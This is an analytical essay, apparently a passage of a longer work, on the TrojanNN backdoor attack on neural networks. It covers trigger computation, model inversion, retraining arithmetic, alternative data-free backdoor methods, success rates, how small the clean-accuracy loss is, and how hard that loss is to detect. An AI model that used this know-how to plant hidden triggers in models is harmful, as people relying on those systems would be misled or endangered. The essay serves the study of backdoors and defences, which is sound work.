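Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect of retraining with a simplified network in which the selected neuron connects directly to the labels. Suppose it has an activation of 10 on a stamped input and 0.1 on a clean one. Retraining raises the weight on its connection to the target label from 0.5 to 1. The neuron's contribution to the target label's score is its activation times this weight:

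| | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stamped input | 5 | 10 |
| Clean input | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Suppose also that the correct label scores 6 on both inputs, and that for now nothing else contributes to the target label's score. On the stamped input, the correct label scores higher than the target label before retraining (6 to 5) but lower afterwards (6 to 10). On the clean input, the correct label scores higher both before retraining (6 to 0.05) and afterwards (6 to 0.1).

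If these were the only two labels, retraining would raise the target label's softmax confidence from 27% to 98% on the stamped input, but only from 0.26% to 0.27% on the clean input. Doubling the weight affects the stamped input far more because the trigger makes the neuron's activation a hundred times higher.

Some real photographs, however, will excite the selected neuron a little without any trigger. For example, a blurry photograph might score only 3 for the correct label, while the selected neuron has an activation of 2 and other neurons contribute 1.5 to the target label. With the original weight of 0.5, the target label scores 2 · 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.5, so the network chooses the correct label. Doubling the weight to 1 raises that score to 2 · 1 + 1.5 = 3.5, so the network mistakes this person for the target.

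Retraining on the plain images corrects for this by lowering other weights, especially those on the remaining connections to the target label. If these weights are halved, the other neurons contribute 0.75 instead of 1.5. The target label's score on the blurry photograph drops to 2.75, and the correct label scores highest again. The target label's score on the stamped version barely changes, because the selected neuron alone still contributes 10. In Liu and colleagues' own diagram, the other three weights into the target label fall from 0.1 to 0.05, from 0.2 to 0.1 and from 0.4 to 0.3.

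These weights cannot fall too far, because the network also uses them to recognise the target person. If the target is A.J. Buckley, an ordinary photograph of him has no trigger and may hardly excite the selected neuron, so nearly all of his score has to come from the other connections. The retraining set also includes the plain image recovered for Buckley, and the loss on that image rises if those connections become too weak. The final weights are a compromise between recognising Buckley and not mistaking other people for him. Because only one recovered image per person represents all the photographs the network might be given, the compromise will be wrong for some of them.

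In VGG-FACE, a neuron in FC6 reaches the labels only through FC7, so there is no single weight to double. Retraining can instead strengthen the selected neuron's connections to many FC7 neurons, and their connections to the target label. The arithmetic is the same along each path, except that FC7's non-linear function can block some of these paths.

### Model inversion before and since

Researchers first studied model inversion as a threat to privacy. In 2014 Fredrikson and colleagues applied it to a medical model used for setting doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and in 2015 they recovered faces from simple face recognition networks. As Chen, Fu and colleagues set it out, the 2015 method minimises

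c(x) = 1 − f(x; t) + AuxInfo(x)

where f(x; t) is the model's confidence that x belongs to label t, and AuxInfo is an optional term for anything else the attacker knows about the input. Liu and colleagues' cost is the square of the first part, and their smoothing step does the work of the second by favouring images in which neighbouring pixels are similar.

A privacy attack fails if the recovered face doesn't resemble the person, even if the network classifies it as that person with high confidence. TrojanNN needs the face only as training data, so it could use a form of inversion too crude to be much of a privacy threat against deep networks. This form changes pixels directly, which on deep networks tends to produce something close to noise.

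Later methods get more realistic images by searching through the inputs of a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture. Given a generator G trained on public photographs of faces, the attacker looks for a list of numbers w that makes the attacked network assign G(w) to the chosen label. Almost anything G produces looks like a face rather than noise. *MIRROR* (An, Tao and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with TrojanNN, uses StyleGAN, a generator that separates coarse features of a face from fine ones. In its user study, an average of 88.4% of participants preferred the results to those of earlier methods. Other networks also assigned the recovered faces to the right person about 15 times as often as faces from those methods.

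A recovered face can look realistic but show the wrong person. Researchers usually count a recovery as successful if a second network, trained on the same private data, identifies the face as the right person. Ho and colleagues rechecked 27 combinations of attack, network and dataset, using the multimodal language model Gemini 2.0 to judge whether each recovered image showed the same person as four real photographs. On pairs of real photographs, Gemini identified 94% of the matches and wrongly reported a match in 4% of the other pairs. By this measure, the success rate was below 80% for every combination, and for one it was 28.4% rather than the reported 91.4%.

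*DiffMI* (2025), which recovers faces with a diffusion model, defends testing on networks that the attacker did not use in the search, arguing that a match there is stronger evidence of a true likeness. Such a match is stronger evidence than one on the attacked network, but Ho and colleagues' results show how misleading it can be when the second network learned the same task from the same photographs.

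So far, better recovery has most clearly helped defenders, who often lack the original training data too. In *DeepInspect*, Chen, Fu and colleagues build a substitute dataset by inversion and use it to search a suspect network for triggers. Chen, Zeng and colleagues measured how much the quality of recovered inputs affects backdoor removal. On a traffic-sign network with a square TrojanNN trigger, clean accuracy after removal was 96% with real images, 45% with images recovered pixel by pixel from random starting values, and 94% with images from their own method, which combines a generator with the penalty described above. Across eight kinds of backdoor, clean accuracy ranged from 17% to 95% with the pixel-by-pixel images and from 87% to 97% with their own.

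The 45% suggests that an attacker with better recovered inputs could preserve more clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues had already suggested in 2018 that better inversion might yield trojaned models that are more accurate and harder to notice. But the 45% can't be used to estimate the effect of TrojanNN's own retraining, because Liu and colleagues start from an average face, smooth the image and leave the earlier layers unchanged.

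Attackers have also continued to use the simpler kind of inversion. *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2024) uses it when the attacker cannot collect data similar to the training set. It reduces noise with a total variation term, the same measure as V, but most of the recovered images don't closely resemble the originals.

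## Why not use an ordinary logo or a simpler method?

An attacker would usually prefer to choose the trigger. A real company logo on a cap looks more natural than a patch of computed colours, and choosing one would save the search for a neuron. Liu and colleagues considered ordinary logos and tried several simpler ways of making an implant before they settled on TrojanNN. These are their results on VGG-FACE:

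| Method | Data needed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate on original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger computed for the output neuron | None | 78.0% | 18.7% |
| Incremental learning | Public photographs of other people | 73.5% | 36% |
| Strengthening neurons that respond to a given logo | Part of the training data | 65% | 64% |
| Predicting the final weights by regression, best case | Part of the training data | 64% | 68% |
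| TrojanNN | Inputs recovered from the network | 78.0% | 100% |

The last row shows TrojanNN's best results. Both figures match those Liu and colleagues report for their largest trigger, which covered 10% of the image.

### What goes wrong with a logo

In the worked example of retraining, the computed trigger raised the selected neuron's activation from 0.1 to 10, and a weight of 1 was enough for the target label to outscore a correct label that scored 6. If an ordinary logo raised the activation only to 0.3, the weight would have to exceed 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20, and on a clean input it would add about 2 to the target label's score instead of 0.1.

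The blurry photograph from that example does much worse. It activates the neuron at 2 even without a trigger, so a weight of 20 adds 40 to the target label's score, while the correct label scores only 3. Halving the other weights, which corrected this photograph's classification before, no longer does so.

Using more neurons doesn't solve the problem. If the logo raises a hundred neurons from 0.1 to 0.3, each weight only has to exceed 0.2, but together the neurons still add about 2 to the target label's score on a clean input. Retraining could cancel a fixed amount by lowering the label's constant *b*, but this amount varies from one photograph to the next.

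Liu and colleagues argue that an arbitrary logo tends to have a small, uniform effect on most neurons. Retraining would therefore have to enlarge many weights, and these changes are hard to compensate for elsewhere in the network.

Liu and colleagues' direct test of a computed trigger against an ordinary logo is weak. When they compared layers, they included the input layer, which has no neuron to compute a trigger for, so they used an arbitrary logo there. The middle layers did better, but they plotted the results without giving numbers. They also retrained every layer in the logo run. With one recovered image per label, this could have damaged the network whatever the trigger was.

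The randomly picked neuron in FC6 may be a better test, although Liu and colleagues didn't intend it as one. The trigger computed from that neuron may have been little more than a random pattern, so its poor results support their argument, at least for retraining on recovered inputs.

### Aiming at the output neuron

A trigger could also excite the target label's output neuron directly, with no need to link an internal neuron to it. Liu and colleagues computed such a trigger with the same size and transparency as one for an internal neuron. It worked on 18.7% of stamped original data and 39.7% of stamped external data, while the internal neuron's trigger worked on 100% of both.

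The equal clean accuracy of 78.0% is little evidence in favour of the output neuron, because there is no later layer to retrain, so the network is unchanged. This version of the attack is an adversarial perturbation confined to the mask.

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. The model was not retrained, and the existing connection between the masked pixels and the target label may be too weak for any pattern to excite the output neuron. But in their own example, the search found a pattern that brought that neuron to 0.987, close to its maximum of 1. That pattern stopped working when there was a face around it.

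This can happen because softmax sets a label's confidence by comparing its score with the scores of all the other labels. The search keeps everything outside the mask at zero, so the target label has little competition. If the other 2,621 labels all scored 0, a score of 12.2 would give the target label a confidence of 0.987. If the trigger contributes the same 12.2 on a photograph of someone whose own label scores 20, the target label's confidence falls to about 0.0004. The higher success rate on external data fits this account, since the network has no label for the people in those photographs and the target label therefore faces weaker competition.

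### Training on other people's faces

Incremental learning extends a trained network to new examples without the old training data. Liu and colleagues tried this by stamping the trigger on photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection that shares no people with VGG-FACE's training data, and training the network on them. The trigger then worked on 99% of stamped photographs from that collection but only 36% of stamped images from the original data.

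The paper attributes the failure of incremental learning to small weight changes. The method preserves a network's existing abilities by staying close to the original weights, and such small changes can't outweigh an answer the network already gives confidently.

The choice of examples may have contributed. Suppose a stranger's photograph scores 3 for the best-matching label. With the computed trigger and the original weight of 0.5, the target label already scores 5 and wins. If the photograph shows a person the network knows, whose own label scores 6, the weight has to rise above 0.6 for the target label to win. Training on strangers raises the weight only weakly. Training on recovered inputs raises it more strongly because the network starts out confident about every one of them.

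Plain fine-tuning on examples that all have the target label can also make the network give that label to every input. *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* attributes this to the last layer, where it says only the weights leading to the target label change. That isn't quite right for a softmax classifier, because the same training also lowers the other labels' scores, which strengthens the bias.

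That attack limits the damage in two main ways. It keeps a copy of the original network and penalises differences between the two networks' outputs, a technique called knowledge distillation. It also adds a penalty from continual learning, the field that studies how to teach a network new tasks without erasing old ones:

Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θ̂ᵢ − θᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is an original weight, θ̂ᵢ is its new value, and Fᵢ estimates how much the network's existing answers depend on it. Weights with a high Fᵢ stay nearly fixed, while the others can change. However, in the attack's main scenario, a face recognition network mistakes an unregistered person for a registered one. This resembles the 99% case more than the 36% case, because the network has no correct label for the unregistered person.

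Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, provide a closer test. They fine-tune the network on substitute images, which need not have anything to do with its task, and minimise

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁

L₀ measures how far the altered network's raw scores on unstamped images are from the original network's. L₁ is the usual loss on stamped images with the target label. During training, the weight on L₁, λ₁, increases when the network is learning the trigger too slowly and decreases when its original behaviour is getting worse.

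They applied this to VGG-FACE with 5,200 photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild and a trigger computed in TrojanNN's way. The attack succeeded on 96.86% of the original data stamped with the trigger, and accuracy on clean data was 76.85%. Training on photographs of strangers can therefore make a trigger override a network's answers for people it was trained to recognise. This means the choice of examples can't be the main reason for the 36%, and Liu and colleagues' own explanation looks better. Matching the original scores protects the network's behaviour directly, instead of keeping every weight close to its original value, so it allows larger weight changes.

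Lv and colleagues also took two networks that recognise everyday objects and trained them on stamped and unstamped faces, using the BadNets approach instead of their own loss. The trigger worked at least 99.95% of the time, but clean accuracy fell to 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 labels. With their own loss, the same networks lost less than one percentage point of clean accuracy. When they fixed λ₁ instead of adjusting it, VGG-FACE's clean accuracy fell by 14 points to 65.05%.

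### Two methods that use some training data

Liu and colleagues also tried giving the attacker part of the original training data. This is often realistic, because a publisher may release a few samples with a model, or the attacker may know some of the people in the training set and find their photographs online.

With this data, they looked for neurons that already respond to a given logo. They ran each image through the network with and without the logo, and kept a neuron if its activation differed by more than a threshold for most images. They then increased the weights connecting those neurons to the labels. The modified network had 65% clean accuracy and 64% attack success. They explain that many neurons responded to the logo, but often none responded much more than the others. They also searched for hidden factors behind the activations, instead of single neurons, but they found this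 unpromising too and give no figures for it.

This result supports their view of ordinary logos, but some of the 13-point loss in clean accuracy may come from their crude method. As they describe it, they only increased weights, while TrojanNN's retraining also decreases some weights to compensate.

The regression method is meant to predict what the weights would be if the attacker had all the training data. Liu and colleagues took a series of subsets of the available data, each containing the one before. On each subset, they trained one network with the trigger and one without, starting from the original weights. They then fitted a curve to how the weights changed as the subsets grew, and extended it to the size of the full training set.

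An exponential curve gave the 64% and 68% in the table. A second-degree polynomial gave 1% for both clean accuracy and attack success. A straight line gave 39% and 80%, but the paper's text and its table differ on which figure is which, so the result is hard to use.

Liu and colleagues conclude that simple regression can't capture how weights depend on training data. Extrapolation also magnifies small errors. Suppose an attacker measures a weight after training on 10%, 20% and 30% of the data and extends a parabola through those points to 100%. An error of 0.001 in the middle measurement becomes an error of 0.063 in the prediction, and errors grow this way for every weight the attacker predicts.

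### Whether the logo itself is to blame

Ordinary patterns work well as triggers when the attacker has the real training data. *BadNets* showed this with a yellow square and a single pixel. TrojanNN freezes the early layers and retrains only on recovered inputs, so it is much less able to teach a network a new pattern. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of such attacks, treats simple patterns made without knowledge of the model as the usual kind of trigger and presents TrojanNN as a more powerful, model-specific exception.

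Liu and colleagues' argument is therefore about attackers without the original data, and even there it turns out to be too strong. Lv and colleagues compared an ordinary trigger, a square of four colours, with one computed in TrojanNN's way. The network sorted small images, 32 pixels on a side, into ten categories such as ships and cats. They trained it on images from a different dataset, after removing those that appeared in both, and measured the attack success rate on stamped images from the network's own task:

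| Trigger size in pixels | Share of the image | Ordinary square | Computed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.56% | 51.97% | 90.77% |
| 5 × 5 | 2.44% | 86.79% | 92.08% |
| 6 × 6 | 3.52% | 91.02% | 93.98% |
| 7 × 7 | 4.79% | 93.52% | 94.79% |
| 8 × 8 | 6.25% | 99.71% | 99.42% |

The computed trigger was far better at the smallest size, but its advantage was gone at the largest. BadNets reached 95.27% at 4 × 4 with real training data, so even the small square failed largely because that data was missing.

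Transparency had a similar but weaker effect. With an 8 × 8 trigger at 20% opacity, the ordinary square succeeded 85.98% of the time and the computed trigger 90.16%. At 40% opacity, both succeeded about 98% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also expected an ordinary logo to disturb the network's normal behaviour, but in this experiment it was no more disruptive than a computed trigger. At all five sizes, clean accuracy was 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points higher with the ordinary square than with the computed trigger, and only one to two points below the unaltered network's 90.38%.

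A network with ten labels is an easier target than VGG-FACE, which has 2,622, so these results don't prove that an ordinary logo would work equally well on VGG-FACE. Lv and colleagues got 100% success on VGG-FACE with a trigger covering 6.25% of the image, but they don't specify whether that trigger was ordinary or computed. They report similar results for the two kinds of trigger on a traffic-sign network.

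An attacker can also add new neurons instead of searching for a responsive one. Tang and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, insert a small extra network that responds to tiny patterns and stays inactive otherwise, so the original network needs no retraining. They report 100% attack success with no loss of accuracy. Unlike TrojanNN, this changes the network's structure, and Lv and colleagues warn that a defender could easily notice the extra branch. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (2024) instead alters a few parameters of the existing classifier, which was enough for 100% attack success with a negligible loss of accuracy.

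## How often did the trigger work in the original experiments?

Besides VGG-FACE, Liu and colleagues tried TrojanNN on four networks. The speech network takes a spectrogram of a spoken digit (a picture of how the sound's frequencies change over time) and returns a digit from zero to nine. The age network assigns a face to one of eight age ranges. The sentence network classifies a sentence as positive or negative, and the last network steers a car in a driving simulator.

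They report these attack success rates for the four classifiers:

| Network | Layers | Neurons | Labels | Original data | External data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 38 | 15,241,852 | 2,622 | 95.5% | 100% |
| Speech recognition | 19 | 4,995,700 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Age recognition | 19 | 1,002,347 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence attitude | 3 | 19,502 | 2 | 90.8% | 88.6% |

The trigger worked, on average, 96.58% of the time on original data and 97.15% of the time on external data. The driving network, with 7 layers and 67,297 neurons, has no success rate because it has no labels.

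The face and age triggers were small computed images covering 7% of the photograph. The speech trigger was a short noise that took up 10% of the spectrogram. In the example from Liu and colleagues' talk, an "sss" at the start of the recording made the network classify a spoken seven as a zero, with a confidence of at least 0.94. The sentence trigger was the five words "trope", "everyday", "mythology", "sparkles" and "ruthless", starting at the 25th word of a 64-word input. In the 2017 report, Liu and colleagues write that they chose words that don't express an attitude, but "ruthless" seems to express one.

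The external faces for both the face and age networks came from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The external speech came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. For the external sentences, the paper cites a set of questions, but the instructions that Liu and colleagues released with their code list a set of film reviews.

*ConFoc* (2020), which tested a defence on the released face networks, reports that the original face data had one photograph per person. Liu and colleagues call these photographs training data. *Neural Cleanse* (2019), another study of defences, notes that Liu and colleagues never specified which images were for training and which for testing.

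### What the percentages count

The attack success rate includes stamped inputs that would have received the target label even without the trigger. This matters much more with two labels than with 2,622. The sentence trigger's target label was "positive". If half the original test sentences were positive and all of them stayed positive, a rate of 90.8% means that the trigger changed the answer on 81.6% of the negative ones. If Liu and colleagues stamped only negative sentences, the trigger changed the answer on 90.8% of them. They don't specify which sentences they stamped.

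The same calculation makes short sentence triggers look much weaker. The one-word trigger "affirming" had a success rate of 75.3% on original data, which could mean that it changed only about half of the negative sentences. The success rate was 76.6% with three words, 90.8% with five and 90.9% with ten.

The speech result in the overview is also slightly too high. It lists 100% success on original data for a trigger size of 10%, but in the detailed results a trigger of that size succeeded 96.3% of the time. The 5% trigger succeeded 82.8% of the time, and only the 15% trigger reached 100%.

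### Why known faces resist the trigger

The face trigger worked on every external photograph in all but two of the settings that Liu and colleagues list. Its success rate on the original data ranged from 36.2% to 100%.

In the real network, a half-transparent trigger worked on 98.7% of external photographs and 59.2% of original ones. The simplified network from the earlier examples helps to explain the gap. There, a known person's own label scores 6, and a stranger's best match scores 3. A full-strength trigger gives the target label 10, which beats both, but a half-strength trigger gives it about 5, which beats only the stranger's 3.

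*ConFoc* contains more direct evidence for this explanation. On one released network, a watermark trigger produced the target label for 81.18% of stamped photographs, and the network gave the correct label for 18.62%. Some photographs count towards both figures, because one of the 40 people in the test was the target himself. Even allowing for this overlap, the network recognised the right person in at least 85% of the cases where the trigger failed. The trigger therefore competed mainly with the correct label, which a photograph of a stranger doesn't have.

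If this is right, the trigger should work better on external data only when that data falls outside the network's labels. Results from the other networks mostly fit this explanation. Audiobook recordings probably contain few isolated digits, so most would fall outside the speech network's labels, and the 5% speech trigger worked on 99.8% of them, compared with 82.8% of the original recordings. External faces still fall within the age network's labels, since any face has an age, and at 70% transparency the age trigger worked slightly less often on them (93.4%) than on the original faces (95.3%). The sentence trigger also worked less often on external data at every length.

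The figure for external photographs matters more when an intruder unknown to the face recognition system uses the trigger, and the figure for the original photographs, on which the attack is less reliable, when an employee wants the system to mistake them for a colleague.

Liu and colleagues do not report how often the altered network identified strangers as the target without a stamp, which would be a useful comparison for the external figures for faces. The network might have made this mistake with some strangers because the retraining set was skewed towards the target label.

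### Shape, size and transparency

Using more neurons made the face trigger less reliable on original data, but its success on external data stayed at 100%. Liu and colleagues also varied the trigger's shape, size and transparency:

| Setting | | Original data | External data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Square | 86.8% | 100% |
| | Apple logo | 95.5% | 100% |
| | Watermark | 59.1% | 100% |
| Size | 4% of the image | 71.5% | 100% |
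| | 7% | 98.8% | 100% |
| | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Transparency | 0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| | 30% | 86.8% | 100% |
| | 50% | 59.2% | 98.7% |
| | 70% | 36.2% | 91.0% |

The 95.5% in the overview is for the Apple logo, which worked best of the three shapes. With the square, which seems to have been the default, the average over the four classifiers would be 94.4% instead of 96.58%.

Transparency made the biggest difference. In the released code, a transparency of 0 means a solid trigger and 1 means no trigger at all. If the stamp is a simple blend with transparency t, then

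stamped pixel = t · photograph + (1 − t) · trigger

For example, if a pixel has the value 100 in the photograph and 200 in the trigger, the stamped pixel is 170 at 30% transparency and 130 at 70%. The fainter stamp is harder for people to notice, but it also changes the network's input less.

The overview lists the face and age triggers as 70% transparent, which is probably a mistake for 70% opacity, or 30% transparency. The default results for the face network are identical to those for 30% transparency, while at 70% transparency the square face trigger worked on only 36.2% of original photographs. The age results also suggest a mistake, because the overview gives 100% for both kinds of data, but the detailed results at 70% transparency are 95.3% and 93.4%. Liu and colleagues don't confirm this reading, but a reader who takes the 70% literally would think that a very faint trigger worked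 nearly every time.

The smoothing experiment combined the three sizes with the four degrees of transparency. With smoothed images, the success rates on original data were:

| Transparency | 4% of the image | 7% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 30% | 54.3% | 79.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 46.2% | 53.1% | 90.5% |
| 70% | 40.6% | 34.9% | 37.5% |

A larger trigger can make up for moderate transparency. At 50% transparency, enlarging the trigger from 4% to 10% of the image nearly doubled the success rate, but at 70% enlarging it didn't help. An attacker who wants to fool the model on known faces therefore needs a fairly large, fairly solid trigger, which people are more likely to notice.

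Transparency affected the age trigger much less, with 100% success on original data at every transparency up to 50%. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because estimating age requires fewer facial features than identifying a person. Another possible reason is that the unaltered age network was right only about 56% of the time, so many of its answers may have been easy to override.

### Why the watermark did badly

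The watermark covered about as much of the image as the square, but its text and symbol were spread across the whole picture. Liu and colleagues blame the network's pooling layers for the watermark's weaker results. A pooling layer divides the preceding layer's output into small blocks and passes on only the largest value in each. If a thin line of the watermark produces a 5 in some block and the face behind it produces an 8, the layer passes on the 8 and discards the 5. A solid square fills whole blocks, so less of the face can override it.

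The activations of the selected neuron support this. Alone, the square raised neuron 81's activation to 107.07, the Apple logo to 94.89 and the watermark to 128.77, assuming that Liu and colleagues list the shapes in their usual order. The watermark activated the neuron most but succeeded least often, while the Apple logo activated it least and succeeded most often. The search computes each trigger on an otherwise empty image, where no face competes with it in the pooling layers, so a high activation at the end of the search is a poor guide to how well a trigger will work on photographs.

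Pooling doesn't explain why the Apple logo beat the square, since both are compact. The difference may be partly chance. In different parts of their paper, Liu and colleagues report four success rates for what appears to be the same square trigger, with the same size, transparency and neuron: 79.5%, 83.65%, 86.8% and 91.6%. With that much variation, the logo's lead of 8.7 percentage points isn't strong evidence that its shape is better. The watermark's deficit of 27.7 points is too large to dismiss in the same way.

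### Later tests of the released face networks

Other researchers measured higher success rates on the two face networks that Liu and colleagues released:

| Test | Square | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, by shape | 86.8% | 59.1% |
| *Neural Cleanse* | 99.9% | 97.6% |
| *ConFoc* | 99.73% | 81.18% |

These results are consistent with the original ones, because the later tests probably used solid triggers. *Neural Cleanse* gives the square a size of 3,481, counting a fully covered pixel as 1 and a partly transparent one as less. That is exactly 59 × 59, or 6.9% of a 224 × 224 image, so every pixel in the square must have counted as fully covered. The later results should therefore be compared with the original 98.8% at 0% transparency, and both are close to it.

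The two later figures for the watermark differ by 16 points, perhaps because the papers used different photographs. *Neural Cleanse* used 10,000 randomly selected images from the VGG-FACE dataset. *ConFoc* used 20 images each of 40 people, chosen because the network rarely misclassified them. Their correct labels should be the hardest to override. *ConFoc* also reports that a significant number of the dataset's images are labeled with the wrong person's name. A network may classify such images with little confidence, which would make the trigger more likely to work in a random sample.

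### The simulated car

Liu and colleagues used an image on a roadside billboard as the trigger, put it in several places around the track, and retrained the network to turn slightly right when the billboard was in view.

The researchers measured the error as the sum of the squared differences between the network's wheel positions and the correct ones. The error was 0.018 on ordinary views, the same as before the attack, and 0.393 with the billboard in view. They don't give the number of views, so the sum can't be converted into an angle. If the figures are averages per view, the typical error rose from about 0.13 to about 0.63 on the wheel's scale of −1 to 1, which is more than a slight turn.

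In the simulator, the altered network kept the car on the road for a normal lap. With the billboards in place, the car turned right and eventually left the track. Each wrong turn changes the network's next view of the road, so a small error can grow over successive decisions, unlike a single misidentified face.

This demonstration shows that the attack can cause a crash, but not how often it does. Liu and colleagues describe one normal run and one with the trigger, and they don't say how many billboards the car passed safely. They also don't report how the unaltered network steered with the same billboards in view, so some of the error could come from the unfamiliar object.

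### Retraining on real data as well

In the variant where the attacker also retrains on the original public dataset, the trigger usually worked less often. Liu and colleagues tested this on the four classifiers and on VGG16 and GoogLeNet, two networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories:

| Network | Original data | External data |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 67.2% | 98.3% |
| Speech recognition | 96.8% | 100% |
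| Age recognition | 84.9% | 86.4% |
| Sentence attitude | 80.1% | 74.0% |
| VGG16 | 99% | 100% |
| GoogLeNet | 66.4% | 99.8% |

For the face network, the trigger's success rate on original data was 28 points below the figure in the overview, probably because retraining on real photographs with their correct labels strengthens the answers that the trigger has to override.

### Running time

On Liu and colleagues' laptop, which had an Intel i7 processor and 16 GB of memory, the steps took this many minutes:

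| Step | Face | Speech | Age | Sentence | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the trigger | 12.7 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Recovering training inputs | 5,000 | 400 | 350 | 100 | 100 |
| Retraining | 218 | 21 | 61 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 5,230.7 | 423.9 | 413.5 | 104.5 | 103 |

The attack took 3.6 days in total on the face network, but the paper's text understates the time. It gives "nearly a day" as the most that the recovery step takes, and "within a single day" as the time needed to trojan a very complex network. The slides from the talk give "several days" for the face network, which agrees with the measurements.

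Recovering inputs took just under two minutes per label for the face network but 40 minutes per label for the speech network, though the speech network is a third of the size. Liu and colleagues don't explain this, but they may have recovered many inputs for each label of the smaller networks, since one per label would give the speech network only ten recordings to retrain on.

The search for one label doesn't depend on the search for any other, so an attacker could divide the labels among several machines. Ten such laptops would recover the face network's inputs in a little over eight hours and finish the whole attack in about twelve.

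## Does the trojaned model keep its accuracy on ordinary inputs?

An attacker wants people to adopt the altered network, so it has to perform about as well as the original when no trigger is present. Liu and colleagues report a modest loss of clean accuracy for each of the four classifiers:

| Network | Before the attack | After the attack | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 78.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
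| Speech recognition | 99.0% | 96.0% | 3.0 |
| Age recognition | 55.8% | 55.6% | 0.2 |
| Sentence attitude | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.5 |

The losses average 2.325 points, which the paper gives as 2.35. The driving network's steering error on ordinary views did not change.

Losing a few percentage points of accuracy can multiply a network's errors if it made few to begin with. The speech network's error rate quadrupled, from 1% of recordings before the attack to 4% afterwards. The face network's error rate rose by a similar number of points, from 22.0% to 24.6%, but this was only about 12% more errors.

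A user would need a fairly large test to notice the face network's 2.6-point drop in accuracy. If the true accuracy is about 78%, accuracy measured on n photographs has a standard error of √(0.78 · 0.22 / n). With 100 photographs, the standard error is 4.1 points, so sampling error could easily hide the drop. With 1,000 photographs, it is 1.3 points, or half the drop.

Liu and colleagues write that they inspected the results and found that borderline cases caused most of the decreases. The blurry photograph in the simplified network is one such case. Its correct label led the target label by only half a point, so changing one weight could reverse their order. But Liu and colleagues don't report how many errors they inspected or how close these were to the border.

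### The correct baseline

Readers can easily take the wrong baseline from the paper. In the text, Liu and colleagues describe the accuracies in their overview table, such as 75.4% for the face network, as those of the benign (unaltered) models, which would mean the attack lowered the face network's accuracy from 75.4% to 72.8%.

Their other results rule this out. In the detailed face results, accuracy after the attack with the Apple logo is 75.4%, a loss of 2.6 points. After incremental learning, they report 73.5% for the face network, a decrease of 4.5 points. Both results imply an original accuracy of 78.0%. For a later experiment, they list each network's new accuracy and its gain over the original. Subtracting the gains gives 78.0%, 99.0%, 55.8% and 79.0%, the same figures as in the "before" column above.

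Liu and colleagues explain in a footnote that they used the training data to check whether the trojaned network kept its original functions. The face results, including the 78.0%, therefore come from photographs the original network had already learned from. The loss of accuracy on new photographs of the same people could be larger or smaller.

### What makes the loss larger or smaller

The face network's loss ranged from nothing to more than a fifth of all photographs, depending on the settings:

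| Setting | | Clean accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | One | 71.7% | 6.4 |
| | Two | 71.5% | 6.6 |
| | All in the layer | 62.2% | 15.8 |
| Shape | Square | 71.7% | 6.4 |
| | Apple logo | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| | Watermark | 74.8% | 3.2 |
| Size | 4% of the image | 55.2% | 22.8 |
| | 7% | 72.0% | 6.1 |
| | 10% | 78.0% | 0.0 |
| Transparency | 0% | 72.0% | 6.1 |
| | 30% | 71.7% | 6.4 |
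| | 50% | 72.0% | 6.0 |
| | 70% | 71.8% | 6.3 |

(The paper lists a loss of 2.52 points for the watermark, but 74.8% is 3.2 points below 78.0%.)

The headline loss of 2.6 points comes from the Apple logo, which lowers accuracy the least of the three trigger shapes. With the square, the average loss over the four classifiers would be about 3.3 points instead of 2.3.

The trigger's size affected clean accuracy the most. Liu and colleagues explain that a larger trigger makes stamped images easier to distinguish from normal ones. The simplified network shows how this could protect clean accuracy. Suppose a small trigger raises the selected neuron's activation only to 4 instead of 10. For the target label to outscore a correct label at 6, the neuron's weight must then exceed 1.5, whereas a weight just above 0.6 is enough with the large trigger. On the blurry photograph, the neuron has an activation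 of 2 and the other connections contribute 0.75, so even a weight of 1.5 gives the target label a score of 2 · 1.5 + 0.75 = 3.75. The correct label scores only 3, so the network misclassifies this person as the target.

This account doesn't explain the results for transparency. A fainter trigger should also excite the neuron less, yet clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points across all four degrees of transparency. The attack success rate on original data fell instead. Liu and colleagues don't discuss why faint and small triggers differ this way.

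The exact drop in clean accuracy from a small trigger is also uncertain. In the experiment on smoothing, 4% triggers left clean accuracy at 61.4% to 61.8%, about six points higher than the 55.2% in the table. In both sets of results, the smallest trigger reduces accuracy by far the most, and a 10% trigger reduces it hardly at all.

The speech network followed the same pattern, losing 7.0 points when the noise covered 5% of the spectrogram, 2.3 at 10% and 1.5 at 15%. The sentence network lost between 3.2 and 4.0 points whether the trigger had one word or ten. Shape had a different effect on the age network, where the watermark lowered accuracy by 11.1 points and the square by only 0.2. Results from one network therefore don't reliably show which shape is best for another.

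### Reusing the network for another purpose

Liu and colleagues also tested the face network on people for whom it has no label. The usual method is to judge whether two photographs show the same person by the similarity of their features, which are values the network computes for each photograph. These judgements were right for 91.6% of pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild before the attack. Afterwards, accuracy was the same in ten of the thirteen settings in the table above.

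The exceptions were 90.6% with all neurons, 90.1% with the 4% trigger and 89.0% with the square. The 89.0% may be a misprint, since the paper gives 91.6% in two other places for what appears to be the same altered network.

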